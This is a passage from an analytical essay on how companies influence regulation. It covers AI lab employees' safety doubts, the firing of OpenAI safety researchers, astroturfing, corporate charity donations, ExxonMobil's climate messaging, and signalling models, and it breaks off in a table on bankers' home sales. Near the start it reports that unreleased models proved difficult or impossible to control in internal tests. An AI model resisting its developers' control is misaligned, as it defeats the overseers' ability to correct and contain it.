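In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November 2026 that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and disagreement about what to do. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep future models inside the companies,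 and others wanted to stop training new ones.

These doubts count against the idea that shares and a common identity have made everyone at the two companies complacent, especially since employees had a great deal to gain from new products at the time. But they don't show that either company has restrained itself. The researchers and employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. A delay that management first opposed but made after staff objected would be stronger evidence of restraint than either statement.

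Employees also take a risk when they go outside the company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and said OpenAI had fired them after they raised safety concerns, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

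Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to protect. Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who explained that California law protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Without knowing what the researchers shared, an outsider can't say whether the company was punishing dissent or a security breach. Either way, the firings may discourage other employees from talking to outside safety groups.

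### Why sincere employees do not settle how a company acts

Suppose ten engineers at a company estimate what an outside audit would cost. Their honest estimates range from $1 million to $10 million and average $5.5 million. The company sends the engineer who said $10 million to testify. The engineer testifies honestly, but the legislature gets an estimate almost twice the average. If the company chooses its experts this way on every question, it can mislead officials even if all its employees are honest.

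The people who hold a belief may also lack the authority to act on it. Researchers can warn that a model is unsafe, but executives decide whether to release it, and they answer to investors and watch their competitors. An executive may share the researchers' fear and still conclude that a more reckless company would take the market if this one stopped. Everyone involved could be sincere, and the company would still act the same as one that cared only about profit.

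A leader's sincerity doesn't settle the question either. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new AI rules, though the rules "would be good for his business over the long-term". Companies probably find it easier to act on beliefs that agree with their interests, so cases where the two conflict are more informative. If employees want a rule that would cost the company money, and the company lobbies against it, the employees' concern is a poor guide to the company's policy.

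A company's lobbying does not prove that its employees are cynical. An engineer who works on safety may dislike the company's position on a bill and have had no part in choosing it. The engineer's technical evidence deserves as much attention and scrutiny as anyone else's.

### Signs that employees can disagree

A company whose employees disagree openly gives outsiders better information than one where everyone agrees, so it helps to find out what happened to the people who objected. If they stay, win promotion and continue to publish, other employees can see that they can object without harming their careers. If most of them leave within a year or two, the views of the remaining staff are a biased sample. A few departures prove little in an industry where people change jobs often, but it is significant if the safety team loses people much faster than the rest of the company.

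Former employees are the natural comparison group if they are free to speak. An observer should check whether a non-disparagement agreement still binds them and whether they would lose their shares for criticising the company. They also have biases, especially if they left in anger or joined a competitor. Their accounts are more credible if they recorded the same concerns while they still worked there, or if several who left for different reasons agree.

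Who receives a complaint also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. A channel to independent directors or a regulator avoids that conflict. Companies can easily publish these policies, yet when campaigners asked them to, one company responded with a legal demand to stop, according to The Information. In Bénabou's model, the whole staff may prefer not to hear bad news once it has arrived, which suggests that companies should commit to such protections early.

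The most useful records show a disagreement that changed a decision. Dated messages might show that management planned a release or a lobbying position, staff objected, and management then changed course. Other useful evidence includes whether employees have publicly supported a bill that their company opposed, and whether those employees still work there.

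## Tracing influence through public opinion, the press and research

An official who never meets a lobbyist or a company engineer still reads the news, hears from voters and consults academic research. If an industry changes what reporters, voters and researchers see as the problem, the official may adopt its view without any contact that a meeting log would record. This influence is harder to trace than lobbying. It is also harder to condemn, because trying to change people's minds is an ordinary part of democratic politics.

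### Three forms of power

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power takes three forms. One side may win an open dispute, as when AI developers persuade a majority of legislators to vote against outside audits. It may keep the dispute from arising, perhaps because a friendly committee chair never schedules the vote. Or it may influence what people want, so that voters who would otherwise demand audits never think of them, or consider them a waste of money.

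Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy and avoided taking a position. Local politicians expected the company to object and left the subject alone, so a register of lobbyists would have shown almost none of its influence.

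Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago. Without such a comparison, it is very hard to prove that an industry has changed what people want, since a critic can attribute any opinion to manipulation. Voters may oppose audits, for example, because of the developers' advertising, or because they have thought about audits and don't like them.

### Speaking through other people

Advertising is the most visible way to influence opinion. For years the oil company Mobil bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for "advertorials", advertisements written like editorials. Readers could see who had paid and allow for it, so a company may prefer to have someone else make its argument. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes a leaked email in which an executive at Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, discussed groups that would defend the product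 and called for "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the message's credibility.

Companies can also pay for the appearance of popular support, a practice known as astroturfing. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that a campaign funded by broadband companies had sent the Federal Communications Commission about 8.5 million fake comments opposing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The investigation did not find that the companies knew the comments were fake. A 19-year-old student had also submitted 7.7 million fake comments in favour of the rule, so an agency that counted comments would have learned very little about what the public wanted.

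Real supporters sometimes submit testimony that a company has written for them. When the bankrupt Ohio utility FirstEnergy Solutions sought a bailout, several groups it had funded submitted favourable testimony. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, examined the files' hidden data and found that a lobbyist for the utility had created every file. According to Chicago Booth, charities that support climate action fund the institute, so it had a reason to look for misconduct, but others could examine the same files.

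### Corporate gifts and what charities tell regulators

Regulators tend to trust a charity more than a company, especially if the charity usually disagrees with business. To find out whether donations affect what charities tell regulators, Bertrand and colleagues looked for charitable foundations belonging to 1,397 large American companies and found them for 532. They used tax records to identify which non-profit groups each foundation had paid, and in which year. They then searched about 980,000 comments that organisations had submitted on federal rules between 2003 and 2016.

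A non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money that year or the year before. Most companies and charities have no interests in common, so only 0.175 percent of all possible pairs commented on the same rule in a given year. The increase was therefore about 0.13 percentage points. The researchers compared each pair with itself in other years, so the result can't be explained by drug companies' habit of funding health charities that comment on the same health rules anyway. In the strictest version of the test, donations made in the year after the comments weren't associated with commenting on the same rule.

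Bertrand and colleagues also used software to compare the wording of comments. After a recent donation, a charity's comment was closer to its donor's than usual for that pair, but the shift was small (about 6 percent of a standard deviation) and only marginally significant. Because two comments can use the same words to argue opposite things, the researchers also measured how negative each comment was. Donations had no detectable effect on how similar the charity's and donor's tones were. The researchers conclude that the charities were not borrowing their donors' vocabulary to attack them. But this test also found no sign of charities moving toward their donors' attitudes.

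When an agency issues a final rule, it also publishes a discussion of the comments. If a group that a company had recently funded commented too, this discussion was more similar to the company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. At agencies that regularly name commenters, it mentioned the company 33 percent more often. Adjusting for the company's lobbying spending barely changed these results. The study can't show that donors got different rules as well as more attention, because the researchers compared comments with the agency's discussion, not with the binding text. Alexander Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject.

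The donations also may not have caused the comments, since companies did not choose recipients at random. Some charities may have taken the company's position in exchange for money. Others may have already held that position and received money because a relevant rule was coming up. Bertrand and colleagues consider this second explanation more benign, but point out that such donations can still mislead a regulator. For example, five charities might favour a rule and five oppose it, with none able to afford to write a comment. If a company pays the five that oppose the rule, the regulator reads five sincere objections and no support.

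Individual cases provide better evidence that money changed a group's position. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, an association of children's dentists stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and described the evidence as "unclear". In 2014, the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments that copied an electric utility's lobbying material word for word. The utility had doubled its donations that year. State regulators cited the comments when they cut energy-efficiency goals by 90 percent, and the branch's director later said the group had to support the utilities if it wanted their money.

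Such cases are not typical of corporate giving. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate giving may be politically motivated. That amount was still two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave to election campaigns, but the share is small enough that a donation alone is weak evidence of an attempt to influence policy.

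### What ExxonMobil knew and what it advertised

The best-measured gap between a company's private and public statements concerns climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) read 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. They recorded each document's position on whether global warming is real and caused by people. Among the documents that took a position, it depended heavily on the audience.

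| Type of document | Number read | Number taking a position | Share of those accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials in *The New York Times* | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81 percent expressed doubt. One from 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate conference, called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 1995, Mobil had helped write an industry group's primer that described climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. An advertorial in 2000 used a temperature graph of the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming might be natural. The scientist who produced the data said this was "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

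In calculating the 80 percent figure for internal documents, Supran and Oreskes chose not to count doubts that were reasonable at the time. Almost all of these documents date from before 1990, when the science was less settled. With those doubts included, only 17 percent accept human-caused warming outright, while 61 percent mix acceptance with doubt, so it would be wrong to say that Exxon's scientists were certain in 1980. The comparison with the peer-reviewed papers is stronger, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s the company's scientists were publishing papers that contradicted its advertisements from the same years.

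ExxonMobil publicly disparaged climate models while its own scientists were making good forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent proved accurate, about as good a record as that of university and government scientists.

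An ExxonMobil vice president, Vijay Swarup, objected that the 2017 study covered only a small share of the company's advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. The second objection is serious because, if Exxon did the research and Mobil bought the advertisements, neither company contradicted itself before the merger. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered with an analysis of 1,448 advertisements and a 1983 Mobil report that described how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. They concluded that each company had separately misled the public and that the merged company continued to. This seems to meet the second objection, particularly for the years after 1999.

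Both sides had interests in the dispute. Swarup relied on a critical review written "at ExxonMobil's request" without mentioning that the company had paid for it. Supran and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the original study, and both have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. They disclosed these ties, and readers who distrust them can check the documents themselves.

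The studies are good evidence that the company misled the public, but they did not measure whether the advertisements changed readers' opinions or government policy. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators had reasons to hold that view that did not depend on the advertisements. Showing capture would still require evidence that connects the campaign with a decision.

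A company can also mislead with true statements. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that the company's public language relied heavily on climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. People do demand energy, but emphasizing this draws attention to the customers and away from the producer.

### Newsrooms and universities

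*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's list of ways an industry can influence the news. Companies may own news organisations, provide income they depend on or have stories censored, and journalists may come to share the industry's assumptions. Ownership is the easiest to see. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns *The Washington Post* and announced in February 2025 that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets. The announcement concerned opinion pieces, so it doesn't show that reporters cover Amazon's AI products differently.

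Shared assumptions are more likely to show in reporters' choice of sources. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of *The New York Times* in which 67 percent of the quotations in articles about AI came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. In another study, which covered 1,000 articles, none of the 25 most-quoted people or organisations came from civil society. Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, because a reporter who covers a new model has to quote the company that made it. It is a stronger sign of shared assumptions if a reporter repeats a company's claim about safety or jobs without asking anyone who could check it.

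Some research funding is meant to produce a particular answer. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Exxon's snake oil*, ExxonMobil spent $30.9 million through 2012 on think tanks and researchers who denied aspects of climate change. In AI, the more common worry is that companies influence which questions academics ask. The companies have most of the computing power and data, pay some professors a second salary, fund doctoral students and sponsor conferences, including the one on fairness and accountability where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper. Its inclusion shows that a sponsored conference can still accept harsh criticism of its sponsors.

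Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for neglected questions by searching the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none was about losing skills by relying on AI. They name the industry's hold on academic research as one of five possible reasons, and say the list rests heavily on their own perception. Their other reasons include the difficulty of measuring such harms and the absence of laws that require companies to address them. Psychologists may also be publishing this research elsewhere. It would help to know whether academics without industry money study these harms more often than those with it.

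### Counting capture in news about AI

Birhane and colleagues also tried to map how the AI industry influences regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", which means claiming to protect the public without doing much about it. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on public debate and evasion of existing law. Almost half of the articles also contained a narrative that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing "the AI race", came third.

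The 249 instances don't measure how captured AI policy is. Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and it couldn't have done so because of how they chose the articles. They took 25 from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "antitrust", "rule" or the name of a large technology company.

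Reporters write about a regulation when people are fighting over it, so a search around contested events will find many companies complaining and few quietly complying. As one would expect, lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of those from Reuters, and movement between government and industry appeared in 24 percent compared with 5 percent. The true frequency could be higher or lower than either figure, because the most effective lobbying may never reach the news.

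The counts also depend on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled these differences by discussion, which removes simple mistakes, but a different pair of readers might still have reached a different result.

Some of the definitions are broader than the one Carpenter and Moss proposed. A company that ignores a privacy law has not necessarily influenced the people who wrote or enforce it. A company that publicly complains of unfair rules counts as "playing victim", whether or not the rules are unfair. The list is useful for deciding where to look for influence, but conduct that matches an item on it is not yet evidence of capture.

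### Two stories about AI

Companies that want fewer rules benefit if officials believe that regulation slows companies down and that China will take the lead if American or European companies slow down. People who want strict AI rules often regard this argument as industry propaganda, but it may be right about some rules and wrong about others. The fall in new apps around the time of Europe's data protection law gives it some support, while the low estimates of the work New York's RAISE Act would require count against it.

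Opponents of strict rules suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to burden open-source competitors. Other critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and job losses. If so, the companies would be using the kind of power that keeps an issue off the agenda. But many academics with no stake in those companies also signed the statement.

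The same company can also benefit from both stories by arguing that AI is dangerous enough to need licences and that the race with China is urgent enough to need subsidies. An observer should assess each claim separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Image campaigns and opinion polls

Companies have begun to spend heavily on AI's reputation, separately from what AI groups spend on elections. Birhane and colleagues describe a multimillion-dollar campaign in 2025 in which Meta presented data centres as a boon to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. A town council deciding on a data centre may face less opposition if residents associate it with jobs instead of electricity bills.

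National polls give little sign that the industry had won people over by mid-2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 percent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

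These figures can't show what any campaign achieved. Concern rose most when ChatGPT became popular, but at the same time the companies were warning about catastrophe, newspapers were reporting on AI's mistakes and millions of people were trying it themselves. Pew's June 2025 survey also came before much of the recent advertising. To measure the effect of Meta's campaign, a researcher would have to compare opinions of data centres in places where the advertisements ran with opinions in similar places where they did not.

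Advertisers may not need to change most people's minds. Large majorities can favour regulation but vote on other issues, so a legislator who ignores their view on regulation risks little. A campaign may target a few hundred officials, or may only need to make a rule seem controversial enough to postpone. An observer who looks only at polls would miss both kinds of influence.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

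Disclosure is the easiest thing to check. When AT&T tried to buy its competitor T-Mobile, a homeless shelter and other non-profits that had received money from AT&T's foundation wrote to regulators in support, and none of them mentioned the money. A regulator who knew about it could have given their letters less weight. Undisclosed funding deprives the audience of a reason to check an argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The same standard applies to the industry's critics. Birhane's laboratory lists its funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. Groups that warn of catastrophe should likewise disclose any donations from employees of AI companies.

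Readers can also check how a donor treated recipients who disagreed with it. The NAACP reported that its St. Louis branch lost funding from Peabody, a coal company, after the branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". A donor that keeps funding its critics is less likely to attach conditions to its money.

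An honest persuader makes claims that other people can test. If a company says a bill will delay its next model by six months, people can ask it which clause causes the delay, but they can't test the claim that the bill is "red tape". A company that warns of a dangerous capability can let outside researchers test the model. Predictions about systems that don't exist yet, whether about extinction or China's lead, are harder to check, but the company should at least be able to say what evidence would change its mind.

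The most revealing comparison is between what a company says in public and in private. Some difference is normal, since an engineer's memo will contain more detail and doubt than an advertisement. A contradiction is more suspicious, such as when a company tells legislators that a safety rule would let China take the lead but assures investors that the rule won't affect its plans.

ExxonMobil's public statements were more reassuring than its own research. If AI companies had invented the danger of catastrophe, they would be expected to do the reverse and sound more alarmed in public than in private. The internal fears that Mills reported at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 are evidence against this. However, people willing to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and their fears are little evidence of whether the rules those companies favour would reduce the danger.

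## Testing whether a company believes what it says

Comparing ExxonMobil's advertisements with its research exposed a contradiction because the company's scientists had written down what they thought. Observers usually have to judge a company's claim before such documents become public. People often sincerely believe something partly because it is profitable, but most observers overlook this possibility and ask only whether the company is lying or telling the truth.

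### Three hypotheses

Suppose a large battery maker tells a legislature that cheap home batteries catch fire, and that every model should have to pass a $5 million test. Its executives may be insincere if they think the cheap batteries are safe enough but want the test because small rivals can't afford it. They may be sincere, having studied the fire reports and reached a conclusion they would also have reached if they sold no batteries. Or they may hold a motivated belief, in which case they do think the batteries are dangerous, but they immediately accepted the reports that supported the test and searched the others for mistakes. If the test had threatened their sales, the same reports would not have convinced them.

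A motivated belief can be true, and the people who hold it aren't lying. People also acquire such beliefs easily. Debaters in the self-persuasion experiment changed their view of the facts after 15 minutes of preparing an assigned side. A motivated belief differs from a sincere one in how its holders respond to new evidence. If new reports find the cheap batteries safe, sincere executives will withdraw their proposal, while those with a motivated belief will probably dispute the reports. A company may employ people of all three kinds, so the question is about the people who decide its policy.

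The same hypotheses apply to a company that opposes a rule. In the blog post *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, Leong warns that an industry may complain of capture to defeat regulation. When a reader asked for an example, the reply gave none. But Leong's main advice, to be as sceptical of companies that oppose rules as of those that request them, is sound without one.

### Why statements prove little

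Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and no one can verify it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain when to believe such claims. Her employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. She will describe herself truthfully if she would be bored in the easy job when able and miserable in the demanding job when less able. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

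The battery maker is in the second position. Whether or not its executives believe cheap batteries are dangerous, they want the legislature to think so.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's, as is often the case, can convey information only in broad categories. For example, suppose a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The legislature wants the strictness of its rule to equal the danger, but the company, which knows the danger, wants the rule 10 points stricter. If the legislature believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to the true one. If the legislature subtracted 10 to correct for this, the company would add 20.

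Now suppose the legislature listens only for "low" or "high", and takes "low" to mean a danger below 30. It sets the strictness in the middle of each range, at 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is 20, the company wants a strictness of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "low". When the danger is 50, it wants 60 and truthfully reports "high". The legislature learns something, though much less than the company knows. If the company wanted the rule to be 25 or more points too strict, no dividing line would keep its reports truthful, and the legislature would learn nothing from them.

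These models cover speakers who know the truth and may hide it. Executives with a motivated belief honestly report what they think, so even a perfect lie detector could not distinguish them from sincere ones.

Officials should not ignore companies' statements altogether, though. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for people who share a language to treat all talk as noise, even though doing so is always logically consistent. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and ask why the speaker wants them to believe it, so a battery maker that reports a fault in its own product deserves more belief than one that reports a fault in a competitor's.

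### When acts reveal more

An act shows that a company believes what it says if a company that didn't believe it would find the act too expensive. Economists call this a costly signal. For example, the battery maker might be able to hold back a finished model of its own for a year, at a cost of $50 million in profit. If its executives think there is a 10 percent chance that fires would cost the company $1 billion, they expect the delay to save $100 million, so they wait. If they think the chance is 0.1 percent, they expect the delay to save only $1 million, so they start selling the model right away.

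The delay isn't a reliable signal of belief if it brings some other reward. Executives who see hardly any danger would also wait if favourable publicity, or a rule that hurt their rivals, were worth more than $49 million to them. An observer therefore has to subtract what a company gains from a sacrifice before treating it as evidence. Even a sacrifice that leaves the company worse off doesn't show whether its executives' belief is sincere or motivated, because executives of both kinds expect the fires.

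### Views held before there was money in them

Leong suggests looking up what people said in public before they had a profit incentive, and checking whether their views changed sharply when their interests did. A chemist who warned about battery fires as a student and founded a company selling safer batteries ten years later did not invent the warning to sell them. This evidence is easy to find. Unlike most of the other tests, it also counts somewhat against motivated belief, because the belief came before the interest.

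However, the old statement has to match the new one. The chemist may have warned about fires as a student but only come to favour a $5 million test once the company could pass it. A company can also quote its founder's early essays selectively. A belief that began honestly may later be sustained by self-interest, if the chemist now has too much at stake to notice that cheap batteries have improved. But a change of mind doesn't prove insincerity, since people learn about a product when they start making it.

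Leong also puts more trust in principled people than in those who push a narrative or attack their opponents personally. This seems a poor guide to what people believe, because zealots often insult people they sincerely disagree with, and an insincere company can hire courteous lobbyists.

### Support that survives an amendment

In the earlier two-firm market, the leader lost money once the rule exempted its rival. A leader that wanted the rule only for profit would therefore stop supporting it after such an exemption. If it still supports the rule, it probably has another reason.

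A fair test uses an amendment that removes the company's advantage but keeps the protection. If small firms make the batteries that catch fire, even a sincere company would object to exempting them, because the exemption would defeat the rule's purpose. The legislature could instead pay for small firms' tests, or accept any test that finds the same faults. If the company opposes those changes, its opposition is much harder to explain as concern for safety.

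Companies can fake this kind of support by praising the amended bill in public while their lobbyists ask for delay. They can also safely support a bill that they expect to fail. Official records often don't show whether the support is real. ProMarket describes an attempt to sort American lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed a measure. Many reports gave no clear position, and some used the word "support" only in describing the bill. Researchers trained software that classified the reports with 86 to 87 percent accuracy, which is good enough for studying thousands of companies but leaves real doubt about any one report. Legislators and their staff are a better source on a single bill because they heard what the lobbyists asked for.

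### Rules that bind the company itself

A company that asks for restrictions on itself can still profit from them if its competitors suffer more, as the two-firm market showed. Kennard makes this argument about climate policy in *Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), and Macedoni and Weinberger make it in *Lobbying for Regulations* about rules that weigh more heavily on small firms.

A company's acceptance of a rule is better evidence that it believes what it says if the rule binds it at least as tightly as its rivals and would change what it does. A battery maker that already tests every model gives up little by accepting a duty to test. It gives up more by accepting an outside inspector who can stop its sales, or fines that exceed the profit from breaking the rule. An observer can check which of the company's products from the last two years the rule would have delayed or blocked, and if there are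 none, the company's acceptance proves very little.

Some companies accept a mild rule to prevent a strict one. A company's motive becomes clearer when someone proposes to strengthen the rule, because a company that took the danger seriously would at least consider the proposal, while one that only wanted to avoid stricter regulation would fight it.

### Sales and releases forgone

Almost any company can describe an ordinary delay as caution, even if the factory was late or the product did not work. Internal schedules would show the real reason. Without them, an observer can check whether the company had already taken orders or booked advertising, and whether competitors won its customers while it waited.

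A company that makes a real sacrifice may also be investing in a rule that would bind its rivals. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a firm that cares only about profit might adopt a clean method before any law requires it. In the model, two firms use a dirty method, and one would be better than its rival at using a cleaner but more expensive method. The government would require the clean method if it were cheap enough, but suspects that it isn't. The better firm can't persuade the government just by saying that it is, because the firm would profit from the requirement whether or not that were true. So it switches voluntarily and loses money for a while, hoping the government will decide that the method is cheap enough and make the rival switch too.

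In a scaled-up version of one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the price is 100 minus total output and the dirty method costs nothing. Suppose the clean method costs the better firm 12.5 per unit and its rival 37.5.

| Situation | Better firm's profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms use the dirty method | 1,111 |
| The better firm switches alone | 625 |
| The law makes both firms switch | 1,406 |

The better firm gives up 486 while it is the only one to switch, then gains 295 in every later period of the same length. If it expects the law to last for two such periods, switching first is profitable.

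The better firm in this example is indifferent to pollution. The public would benefit from the law if the clean method cost that firm nothing, but not if it cost 12.5. If only a low-cost firm finds it worthwhile to switch early, the government learns the firm's cost from the switch and adopts the law only when the public gains. If a high-cost firm would sometimes switch early too, the government can't be sure of the firm's cost and may adopt a law that leaves the public worse off.

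Denicolò applies the model to the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its standards on it. The industry's trade association opposed the strict rules that California introduced in 1992, but Arco supported them. A later study found that the rules left the market more concentrated. Arco's behaviour fits the model, but it would also fit a company that wanted cleaner air and had developed a gasoline that could help.

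Denicolò accepts that this strategy works only under restrictive conditions. The firm has to gain from its rival's higher costs and care enough about later profits, and the government has to be undecided. Firms may also exceed a standard to please customers or head off regulation. A firm trying to head off regulation would not lobby for a stricter law, so a firm that does is acting either strategically or out of conviction.

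An observer can then check whether the firm shares its method. If the rival could also use the clean method for 12.5, the law would cut the better firm's profit from 1,111 to 851, so a firm that wanted only profit would keep its patents and know-how to itself. A firm that gives them away and still asks for the law is much more likely to mean what it says.

### Statements to investors, staff and lawmakers

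In 1970 Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, warned that the Clean Air Act could stop car production and was a threat to every person in America. In its annual report for that year, Ford told shareholders that it had "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2017) uses these statements to introduce a wider comparison of what companies tell regulators and what they tell investors.

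*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) provides the theory behind such comparisons. It shows that a public statement may be credible even if neither audience could trust a private one. Suppose that convincing a regulator that a rule would be ruinous is worth $10 million to a company if the claim is true and $4 million if it is false. Convincing investors that the rule is harmless is worth $8 million if true and $6 million if false. In private, the company will always tell the regulator that the rule is ruinous and investors that it is harmless. In public, it has to choose one story, and it does better by telling the truth, gaining $10 million rather than $6 million if the rule is ruinous and $8 million rather than $4 million if it is harmless.

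The arrangement fails if one audience matters much more to the company than the other. It also depends on each audience learning what the company told the other. Ford's two statements were both public, but somebody had to compare them.

Coleman compared what 36 public companies told regulators and investors about American renewable fuel requirements between 2010 and 2013. Sixteen of them, mostly oil companies, opposed higher requirements for ethanol, and 20 were ethanol producers or related businesses. *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) reports that the opponents described about three ways the requirements would harm them in each year's comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, but fewer than one in their annual reports from the same period. Some told the agency that it was infeasible to comply but told investors that they were well placed to meet even the higher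 future targets. The ethanol companies, which expected to benefit, were more consistent.

The annual reports are probably closer to what the companies believed. Coleman notes that investors can sue over misleading statements, while companies face no such penalty for misleading regulators. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik describes cheap talk as one extreme and information that a speaker can withhold but not falsify as the other. Annual reports fall between these extremes, because a company can lie in them but risks being sued.

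Part of the gap may be innocent. An annual report covers a whole business, and a harm that deserves a page in a comment on one rule may be too small to mention to shareholders. A warning can also be true even if the company tells shareholders something different. The opponents of the fuel standard may have exaggerated, but they were right that parts of it were out of reach. Congress had required 500 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, which is made from plant fibre, for 2012, and according to Coleman producers made none. For 2014 the agency proposed a total well below the legal target, because most cars couldn't run on that much ethanol.

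Coleman suggests that regulators ask companies to attach extracts from their investor filings to their comments, and advises corporate lawyers to make the two consistent. That would discourage exaggeration. But once lawyers check every document, consistency may show only that the lawyers were careful. A company's messages to its staff then become more useful evidence, because fewer outsiders will see them. For example, if the battery maker really thinks cheap batteries are deadly, it has probably told its own employees not to charge them in the office.

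### Private choices

People also reveal what they believe when they spend their own money. After the American housing crash of 2007 to 2009, many people suspected that the bankers who had turned home loans into securities had known the crash was coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) reasoned that bankers who expected a crash would have protected themselves when they bought and sold their own homes.

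Cheng and colleagues took 400 middle managers in this business, known as securitisation, mostly at random from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had less reason to know about mortgages. The researchers used public records to trace all three groups' home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

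| | Securitisation staff | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2006, per 100 homeowners | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Average price paid in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

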